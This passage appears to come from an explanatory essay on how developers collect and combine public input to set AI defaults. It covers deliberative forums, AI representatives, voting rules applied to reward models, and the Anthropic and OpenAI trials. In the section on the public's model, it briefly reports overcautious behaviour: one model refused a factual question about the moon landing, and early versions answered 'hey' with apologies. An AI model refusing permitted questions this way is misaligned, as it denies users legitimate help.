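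Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that did not change are also informative, because people kept them after hearing the case against them. That is fair, since an opinion that survives criticism is a better basis for a norm than a first reaction. But if most opinions stay roughly the same, a good survey may be enough for many questions, and organisers can reserve deliberation for those where information or argument is likely to matter.

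The participants were also unusually interested in AI. YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, and roughly a third expressed interest. Of the 3,974 invited to deliberate, 39% took part. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, sex and education, but weighting can't fully correct for a greater interest in AI. Taking part can also increase that interest. The share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country. At a further Meta forum in October 2024, it rose in Turkey from nearly 70% to 84%, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. A company that organises such a forum is introducing people to the kind of product it sells, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the briefing material.

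The 2024 forum brought together about 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They preferred AI agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that, after outside feedback, Meta agreed to disclose more about how it uses the results. The lab also planned calls to tell past participants what resulted from their input. Disclosure helps, but it is weaker than a promise to adopt what the participants decide.

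In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab for a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. It covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, and its results are directly relevant to underspecified requests. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants again wanted agents to adapt to the user's culture, and to do so by asking about norms. They preferred this to having agents infer norms from location or language, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). A user in Delhi who writes in Hindi may not share the values that a developer associates with Delhi or Hindi.

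The main drawback of deliberation is the time it takes. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, say that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 people because organisers need facilitators, careful sampling and money to pay participants. A civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, spent three weekends discussing how local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, its 40 members spent more than 1,000 hours in total and approved 35 recommendations. Software can do some of the facilitation, as it did in Meta's forums, but it cannot shorten the time people need to read, listen and reconsider.

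### Interviews about the values behind a choice

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted more detail than statement voting provides, with less effort than a forum requires. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and had a GPT-4 chatbot interview them. Each participant chose one of three contentious requests and explained what a chatbot should consider when answering it. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

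When someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good the rule protects, or when the person had faced a similar choice and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised the answers on a "values card". One card would have the chatbot look for wiser, more experienced people in the girl's life who could give her perspective. This gives a model more specific guidance than "tradition" or "authority" does, and people who disagree about abortion law may still accept it as good advice. 97% of participants arrived at a card.

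The researchers next had to decide which values should guide the model. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. They call the resulting network of 85 values and 100 links a moral graph.

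They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores well if people consider it wiser than other values that score well. If participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A over B also counts in favour of D, which it would not in an ordinary vote.

This can raise the rank of values informed by relevant experience without anyone appointing experts. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". Its rank rose under PageRank as the researchers counted more participants' judgments, but fell slightly under a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is only one value on one topic and may not generalize.

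Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. Of those who took part, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph placed their own value fairly, even when others had judged another value wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two statement votes on Polis with comparable samples, and the interviews scored higher on every question about legitimacy. The additional resources needed were mostly computing, with the model processing about 35,000 tokens, or word fragments, per participant.

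The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers had GPT-4 write each one to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and a skilful story about the reverse change might also have won a majority. They acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the results. A developer could test for this by giving different participants stories in each direction and keeping only the links that a majority endorses in one direction but not the other.

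The choice of question also helped produce agreement. People who agree on how to advise a frightened girl may still disagree strongly about whether abortion should be legal. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that in some conflicts, no value would seem wiser to both sides, and suggest voting or separate models for those cases. They had not yet tested whether users prefer a model trained on a moral graph.

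### AI agents that speak for a person

An AI representative asks a person for their views, as an interviewer would, and then argues for those views in a discussion with other people's AI representatives. Researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested this idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026).

They started with 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents representing invented people drafted policies on groups of AI agents working together. The agents agreed at the earliest possible point every time, and the invented people were easily satisfied with the wording. General language made agreement easy, as it does with popular statements on Polis. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead, so that more money for one meant less for another. On privacy, for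 example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 746 participants to match the American population by age, gender, race and politics. Each went through three procedures in random order. In direct discussion, the participant debated the budget with four AI agents playing other people. With an AI representative, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf. In the single-AI procedure, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four mock interviews with invented people.

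Participants rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10, with averages of 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the AI representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues calculate that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The difference in perceived fairness between representatives and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

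The 68% figure depends on the measure of satisfaction. It comes from a questionnaire that participants completed after each procedure, in which representatives scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI, or 68% of the 0.38 gained by direct discussion. The same calculation gives 58% for participants' comparisons of all three procedures at the end, and 40% for ratings they gave during the procedures.

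The study also did not compare AI representatives with deliberation among people, since the other voices in the direct discussion were AI agents too. Participants who were asked to imagine a discussion with other humans split evenly on whether they would prefer it to a representative. Enríquez and colleagues would regard the missing human contact as a serious loss. They argue that AI should help citizens deliberate without doing it for them, because people have to take part to change their minds and learn to understand opponents. The experiment gives their argument modest support, since participants shifted their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them.

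A separate experiment examined what makes an agent influential. The researchers ran 5,947 discussions among agents for invented people and randomly varied the instructions, the order of speaking and the underlying model. They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one that the represented person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage the person would give to priority i, and gᵢ is the group's final percentage for that priority. If someone wants 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the similarity is 80.

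Agents gained influence when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative. They also gained influence by speaking later and by stating exact figures, especially without exaggeration. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the four other models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. With almost 6,000 discussions, even a small advantage can be statistically significant. But any such advantage is a problem for a procedure meant to give people an equal voice, because someone who knows how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, would have more influence.

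The human experiment suggests that people would use these advantages. Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, compared with speaking for themselves, and one participant with a milder agent complained that the agent had been "steamrolled". Each person has a reason to want a stubborn, long-winded agent, but if everyone has one, the discussion gets longer and nobody gains an advantage. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

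Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but they have not tested this. An organiser could also give everyone the same model and the same word limit. With those rules, AI representatives might be suitable for setting the many minor defaults that no assembly has time to discuss, as long as people can read what their agent said and overrule it.

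## Combining answers that disagree

However a developer asks people what they want, some answers will conflict, so the developer needs a rule for combining them into one default. Training on preference data also settles whose choices prevail, although it looks more like measurement than voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states that every way of training a model on preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, therefore applies to this training.

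Suppose a chatbot could answer the question about car-free streets in three ways. It could recommend expanding them (answer A), set out the arguments on both sides (answer B), or decline to discuss the question (answer C). Of the people asked, the 51% who support expansion rank A first, B second and C third. The 49% who oppose it rank B first, C second and A third.

### How a reward model counts votes

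*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry formula as the standard basis for a reward model:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Here r(a) is the score of output a. Two outputs with equal scores should each win half of the comparisons between them, and an output that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

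Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a model trained on choices made by people with different views ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up the shares of people who prefer an output to each of its rivals. The result holds if people compare all pairs equally often and the model is free to give each output any score.

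At the best fit, each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Of any two outputs, the one with the higher score has more predicted wins, because the formula gives it better odds against every shared rival and better than even odds against the other output. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the actual wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
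| A (recommends expansion) | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| B (sets out both sides) | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| C (declines) | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.49 |

A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, but B has the most total wins, so the reward model scores B highest. B's score is about 0.71 points above A's, and A's is about 0.80 above C's. From these scores, the model predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do. The prediction is too high because B's unanimous win over C raised its score, which the model also uses to compare B with A.

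The next stage of training steers the generator toward high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that, without a penalty for departing from the original model, the generator would produce the Borda winner every time, even when opinion is almost evenly split.

### Whether the majority's favourite should win

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) regard this as a fault. In their example, three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Across all pairwise comparisons, red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would favour red although most of the group like blue best. If green were removed, blue would win by three votes to two, even though nobody had changed their opinion of red or blue.

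The chatbot example has the same weakness, because A would win if C were not an option. Whoever writes the candidate answers can therefore change the default by adding a poor one. A model usually writes them, so a developer can do this by accident. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also gain by lying. If all the supporters of expansion pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, and A would win.

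Still, B seems the better default here because it is nobody's last choice. A has a majority of only two points, which is a weak reason to give the other 49% of users the answer they like least. Supporters who want a recommendation can still request one.

That defence assumes that A's supporters find B nearly as good. If they find B useless and opponents barely mind A, then A would do more good overall, but the recorded choices would be the same because rankings don't show how strongly people feel.

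Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot for university applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which saves the majority a little reading but could deprive poorer students of the chance to afford college. With only two options, the Borda count and a majority vote always produce the same winner, so switching between them would not help these students.

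### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly a rule can do when it sees only comparisons. They define distortion as a ratio:

distortion = best achievable average welfare / average welfare under the rule

Distortion describes the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that people get all the welfare they could have had, and a distortion of 5 means that they may get only a fifth of it.

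The calculation assumes that each output gives each person a welfare between 0 and 1, and that the developer collects a practically unlimited number of comparisons. It also assumes that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry formula, so they pick the better output more consistently when the difference in welfare is larger. The parameter β sets how strongly that difference affects their choices. At β = 10, someone who values two outputs at 0.6 and 0.4 picks the better one 88% of the time.

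If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. The maximal lottery, which chooses an output at random using carefully set probabilities, achieves this bound. Gölz and colleagues showed that the Borda count's distortion is at least about β for large β, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) later proved that it is never much higher. At β = 10, the maximal lottery guarantees about a fifth of the best average welfare and the Borda count about a tenth.

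The gap is wider in real training because developers normally keep the generator close to its original behaviour. Under that constraint, the distortion of reward-model training can grow exponentially with β, and it can have no limit when the two outputs in a comparison are not chosen independently. Nash learning, a training method that aims for outputs no rival can beat on average, keeps the β/2 guarantee.

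These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose far less. Average welfare can also be high while one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole, not its subgroups. The paper investigates whether a generator that adapts to information about each user could give several overlapping groups the same guarantee at once.

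### Minimum conditions for a fair rule

Another way to judge a rule is to check it against axioms, conditions that any acceptable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) focuses on two. Unanimity, or Pareto optimality, requires the rule to rank one output above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must return that ranking.

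The Borda count meets the unanimity condition, but a reward model may be unable to reproduce the Borda count. Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which score an output by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model cannot change one output's score without affecting others that share its features. They prove that the usual training can violate both axioms for these models, and they construct a different rule that satisfies both.

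Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure of unanimity by comparing the weights to a limited budget. Comparisons that are common or involve large differences have the most influence on how training allocates that budget. Training can therefore reverse a ranking that everyone agrees on when the difference is small. They also apply the result to written principles by treating each one as a voter. In that setting, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can still score higher.

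Hollender and Kraiczy found that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, which compute scores using more complicated formulas or a simple neural network. They restored it for linear models by changing the data, in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover every kind of difference evenly and all differences are the same size. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the algorithm, and reports fewer violations of both axioms than linear Bradley–Terry training on artificial and real preference data.

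The proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so we can't infer from them how often commercial reward models make such errors. A developer could find out by collecting pairs of outputs on which all its annotators agree and counting how many the reward model ranks the wrong way.

### Requiring support from every group

Platforms such as Polis report each statement's support among groups of people who vote alike. Group-aware consensus turns these rates of agreement into one score by multiplying them:

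group-aware consensus = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here pᵢ is the share of group i that agrees, and k is the number of groups. Suppose one group makes up 70% of the people, and 95% of that group agrees with a statement, but only 20% of the other group does. The statement's overall support is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 72.5%, but its group-aware score is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement with 60% support in both groups has less overall support but a higher score of 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36.

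The formula protects minorities because it ignores group size, so a larger group cannot outweigh a smaller one's opposition by turning out in greater numbers. This makes the score attractive for choosing the principles of a public constitution, and one of the trials in the next section used it for that purpose.

But multiplying the groups' approval rates also favours vague statements, which already do well in statement votes. If 95% of each of two groups agreed that "pictures of doctors should be fair", that statement would score 0.90. A rule that half of all generated doctors should be women might win 80% of one group and 50% of the other, and would score 0.40. Organisers can reduce this problem if, before counting the votes, they reject statements that don't settle how the generator should answer any actual request.

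The result also depends on how the software draws the groups. A minority that makes up a tenth of every group gets no protection, however strongly its members object, while a minority of the same size placed in its own group can block almost any proposal. Adding groups also lowers the scores. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four, so scores from different consultations are not comparable.

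### Helping the worst-off, sharing seats and drawing lots

A developer could instead choose the output that is best for whichever group likes it least. This rule protects a group that would otherwise suffer badly, but it ignores everyone else's gains, and a group can exploit it by exaggerating its dissatisfaction. It also requires a way to compare how satisfied different groups are.

Proportional representation suits cases where several outputs can be chosen. In a set of five statements, a group that makes up a fifth of the population and agrees on something would have a claim to one statement. This preserves real differences, but it cannot supply a single default output.

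Drawing lots is one way to combine answers that disagree. The simplest version picks a person at random and uses their favourite answer, so each answer's chance of being chosen equals its share of support. Over thousands of requests for a picture of a doctor, this rule would produce a mixture of doctors, although each user would see only one. The drawback is that it will sometimes produce an output most people detest.

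A maximal lottery avoids some of that risk. It sets each option's probability so that no other option or lottery would get more votes than it on average. If one option beats every rival, the lottery always picks that option. It mixes options when majority preferences form a cycle, as when one person ranks red over blue over green, another green over red over blue, and a third blue over green over red. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for language models and prove that Nash learning approximates them.

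| Rule | Result for the car-free streets example |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A |
| Total wins (Borda count) | B |
| Best for the worst-off group, judged by rank | B |
| Proportional representation with two places | A and B |
| Favourite of a random person | A 51% of the time, B 49% |
| Maximal lottery | A every time |

The maximal lottery has the stronger guarantee on average welfare, but in this case it always gives 49% of people their last choice. A developer that cares most about pluralism might reasonably accept a weaker guarantee to get a default that fewer people reject.

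### Statements that a language model drafts

All these rules choose among existing options. A language model can also write new ones, and a new statement may suit a divided group better than anything its members proposed.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this at DeepMind. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in Britain, in 746 small groups, and asked them to write opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. A fine-tuned language model read a group's opinions and drafted 16 statements. A reward model then predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft, based on what that person had written. The researchers averaged the predictions for each draft, and the group rated the draft with the highest average.

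Participants preferred these statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. They also preferred the best of three drafts to the best of the other members' own opinions 65% of the time, but those opinions had not been written to win over a group. Members initially disagreed about what to do on about half the questions. On 41% of those, every member agreed at least somewhat with at least one draft.

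The researchers also secretly left out some members' opinions when producing drafts. Those members rated their agreement with the results 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, but their quality ratings did not reliably differ. The statements therefore reflected what particular people had written and were not just pleasant to read.

In a less reassuring published example, three participants considered whether to lower speed limits. One said yes, citing pollution and deaths, while the other two mostly favoured keeping the current limits. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate and that people needed more education about the effects of driving too fast, including pollution. This statement included the dissenter's reasons but left out their support for lower limits. It may be a fair compromise, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that all three people opposed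 lower limits.

Bakker and colleagues also compared choosing drafts by average agreement with choosing drafts that best suited the least satisfied member, and found no reliable difference in how people rated the results. They suggest that the drafts chosen by average agreement already took minority views into account. The selection rule has little effect when every draft is an acceptable compromise, so this finding may not hold for larger or more hostile groups.

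The "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, uses two rounds of voting. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a language model first samples 16 statements, software predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and the winner goes forward. After four such runs, the members themselves rank the four winners. Both rounds use the Schulze method, under which a statement that beats every rival one to one always wins. Groups that used the system moved toward a common position, including in a citizens' assembly setting, and minority opinions had some influence on the winning statements.

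Chooi and colleagues object that this influence is an average across experiments and isn't guaranteed. Under the Schulze method, even a slight majority can override a minority completely. Suppose the model drafts 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slim majority prefers it.

In generative social choice, a framework by Fish and colleagues, a language model writes statements designed to appeal to particular groups, and a procedure selects several that together represent the population. People don't have to agree on one statement, so a minority can have its own. But if the generator can give only one answer, the developer must still choose a default.

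For a single statement, Chooi and colleagues propose a right of veto that grows with a group's size. A group containing 30% of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer at least roughly 70% of the possible statements to it. More exactly, a group can block a statement when:

share of statements its members all prefer > 1 − group's share of the people + ε

The small margin ε makes the procedure workable when the number of possible statements is unlimited. Statements that no group can block form the "proportional veto core". In the car-free streets example, with the three answers weighted equally and ε set to zero, opponents prefer two-thirds of the answers over A, which is more than the 51% they need to block it. Supporters prefer only one-third of the answers over B, less than the 49% they need, so B stays in the core.

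To find such a statement, a language model drafts a large batch, then randomly chosen people, one after another, each strike out the remaining statement they like least until one is left. The number of drafts and votes needed depends on how small a margin the organisers want, not on the size of the population.

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on six American political topics, with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements for each trial. Each rule used only 20 of each. They measured the smallest margin at which nobody could block the chosen statement, so a lower number means better common ground. On abortion, a veto-based rule averaged 0.0008, the Borda count 0.0075 and the Schulze method 0.0108. A vote counting only first choices averaged 0.0865, worse than choosing at random (0.0609). Among the voting rules, the Borda count came second on every topic. This supports treating it as a compromise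 rule, although the voters were language models playing invented people.

Having a language model write the common-ground statement from the 20 proposals also worked fairly well on abortion, with an average of 0.0055. But the model's compromise can be far from the middle of the group it is meant to serve. When the simulated voters were all conservatives, the average rose to 0.2313, worse than a random choice, while the veto rule's stayed at 0.0013.

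Vetoes do not remove that influence entirely, because they only eliminate the worst of the model's drafts. As with ratings, people cannot choose a view that the model never writes. The drafting prompts should therefore start from participants' opinions, and participants should be able to add their own statements.

### Minority views in AI summaries

Large consultations often use a language model to summarise what people wrote before anyone votes or decides. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. Two of the questions were about tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, and the researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country.

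Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for the broader question. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen opinions had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority groups does not explain the difference.

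The people who felt outnumbered hardly overlapped with the people who made unusual arguments. Those who felt outnumbered often held common views but expressed them with uncertainty, while those who made unusual arguments often didn't realise their arguments were unusual. A developer that checks only for rare opinions would therefore miss many people who already expect others to ignore them.

The gaps are small, and a trained model scored the summaries. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), though much better than those of general-purpose models. Even so, the error runs in the same direction across models, and a consultation may summarise its summaries several times. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that minority views are often under-represented in both training data and summaries.

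*Democracy's Compression Problem*, an August 2026 essay by Beth Simone Noveck for Reboot Democracy, argues that AI summaries of public input should keep disagreement visible, let readers trace claims back to what people said, and allow the people represented to contest the result. An organiser can put this into practice by sending participants the draft summary, asking whether it includes their view, and publishing the answers by opinion group. If one group answers "no" much more often than the others, the organiser should correct the summary before anyone bases a rule on it.

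## Two trials from public input to written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have each turned public input into written rules. Both published enough detail to trace who made the decisions between collecting participants' opinions and settling the final wording.

### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the method and results in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic's blog post of the same title adds a frank list of the judgment calls.

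The organisers first had to decide who counted as the public. They considered recruiting through social media, newspaper articles, their own contacts and groups such as Black in AI. They chose a sample of 1,002 US adults that was representative by age, gender, income and geography. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it.

Huang and colleagues also admitted only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it. In pilots without this screen, people had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They assumed the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having recently discussed generative AI. People with little interest in AI probably had less say, though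 chatbots may still affect them.

Participants voted on short statements on a modified version of Polis. Each had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The organisers supplied 21 examples to show what a suitable statement looked like, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing rules. The organisers doubt these examples affected the outcome, because mainly the earliest voters would have seen them. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

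The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself, using criteria set in advance. It removed those that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant, unintelligible or technically infeasible, leaving 275. For example, it cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. It also cut a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Anthropic accepts that reasonable people could disagree with such decisions.

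The researchers scored the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the rates of agreement in each opinion group. There were two groups in the voting data. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own rules, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% agreement in both groups (0.85² ≈ 0.72).

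The researchers chose this demanding level of support to get a list of rules about as long as the one Anthropic's staff had written, rather than to be strict. They knew their training method worked with a list of roughly that length and did not want to risk a different one. If the staff's list had been shorter, the same votes would have produced fewer rules from the public.

The cut-off also removed the main disagreements. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the final rules took no position on which should come first.

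Next, the researchers merged similar statements. Ten about objectivity became four, and three about racism and sexism became one. Merging stops an idea from gaining weight just because several people proposed it without seeing one another's versions. It also discards evidence of how many people cared about the idea. Anthropic's own rules used the word "harmless" six times, and the company is not sure it was right to remove the public's repetitions.

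Finally, the researchers turned the statements into training instructions. Because the training uses each principle to choose between two responses, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This rewording turns a prohibition into a ranking. "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" became part of a principle that favours whichever response "least encourages racism or sexism", even if both responses are racist.

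The finished document has 75 principles. Some give real guidance, such as favouring a response that asks for clarification when a question is unclear. Others give almost none, such as favouring the response that is "most acceptable", is "more convenient" or has "the most good qualities".

The principles can also conflict. The trial covered only text, but if a developer applied its rules to pictures of doctors, the principle about staying close to facts might favour matching the makeup of the workforce, while the one about accepting all types of people might favour more variety. Huang and colleagues set no priorities among the principles and left such trade-offs to the model.

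### How the public's model behaved

About half the concepts in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The researchers trained the two models identically except for the rules, so any differences between the models should come from the rules.

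| Test | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harm, rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The two rating scores come from people who talked to two models at once and chose between their responses. Huang and colleagues label the last score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better. The gap is small either way, since a 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons on the usual formula for such ratings. Huang and colleagues call the difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference.

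The bias result is more relevant to underspecified requests. It comes from BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on a stereotype when the accompanying text does not contain the answer to a question. The public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including age, religion and disability. Anthropic calls the difference "clear but small".

A further test compared the models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans. The public's model resembled the respondents 2 to 3 percentage points less, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often. The Americans who chose its rules had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is different from one that shares their opinions. Resemblance to public opinion is therefore a poor test of whether a developer has done what the public wanted.

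The model with the public's rules answered factual questions more readily. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer. That is a gain in accuracy, although one example cannot show how general the gain was.

Early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their "inappropriate and harmful" earlier responses, because the training rewarded harmlessness too strongly. The researchers also used the same training prompts for both models, although some of the public's principles were irrelevant to those prompts. Anthropic now thinks this was probably a mistake, and it may have hidden some effects of the public's principles. The researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles, so the evidence that the public steered the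 model is indirect.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) nevertheless called the trial a success and hoped that communities elsewhere would train models suited to their own cultures. The public's model remained a research model, but Anthropic later added one principle from the work, encouraging respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI's survey, 2025

OpenAI asked people about cases instead of rules. It ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people before revising the Model Spec in February 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the larger exercise that followed in August.

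OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI selected prompts for which the best response might be a matter of opinion. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* preserves one of them, a request for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini. For each prompt, OpenAI generated three responses to represent different realistic opinions and added one from its GPT-4o model. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts, ranking the four responses and giving reasons.

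A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to its interpretation of the Model Spec, which the participants did not have to read. Its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

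The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it appears. If it counts pairs of responses, guessing would already give 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model was also trained on human preference data. Where the Spec was unclear, the model could have relied on what people usually like, and any resulting match would count as agreement with the Spec.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated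 version missed this. But a researcher cannot read every response if there are many more participants.

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. It was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of authority.

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), which reproduces the wording. The new one allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician, party or campaign. Both forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording makes it clearer that a user can request a speech for or against a particular candidate.

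OpenAI did not adopt two other requests. Many participants wanted chatbots to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company feared this would enable large-scale targeting of individuals. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and product work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) defends this kind of caution, arguing that people doing a brief ranking task may not fully evaluate safety.

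The concern about targeting is reasonable, because a million individually tailored letters could distort an election even if one persuasive letter may be harmless. But OpenAI's own task design kept participants from considering this risk, since it showed them separate prompts and didn't ask them to weigh one principle against another or think about effects on society. A forum with briefing papers and opposing experts, like those Meta held, could have explained this risk to participants and recorded whether they changed their minds.

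OpenAI also never showed the participants its proposed wording, and it admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant. A final vote on the few changed passages would have taken little work compared with the rest of the survey.

### Who controlled the result

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda? | Participants, within the organisers' brief and moderation | OpenAI, which chose the prompts and responses |
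| Who could refuse the result? | The organisers; Anthropic had not promised to use the rules in a product | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Did participants approve the final wording? | They voted before the merging and rewording | No |
| Did it reach a product? | One principle, on disability | Yes, through changes to the Model Spec |

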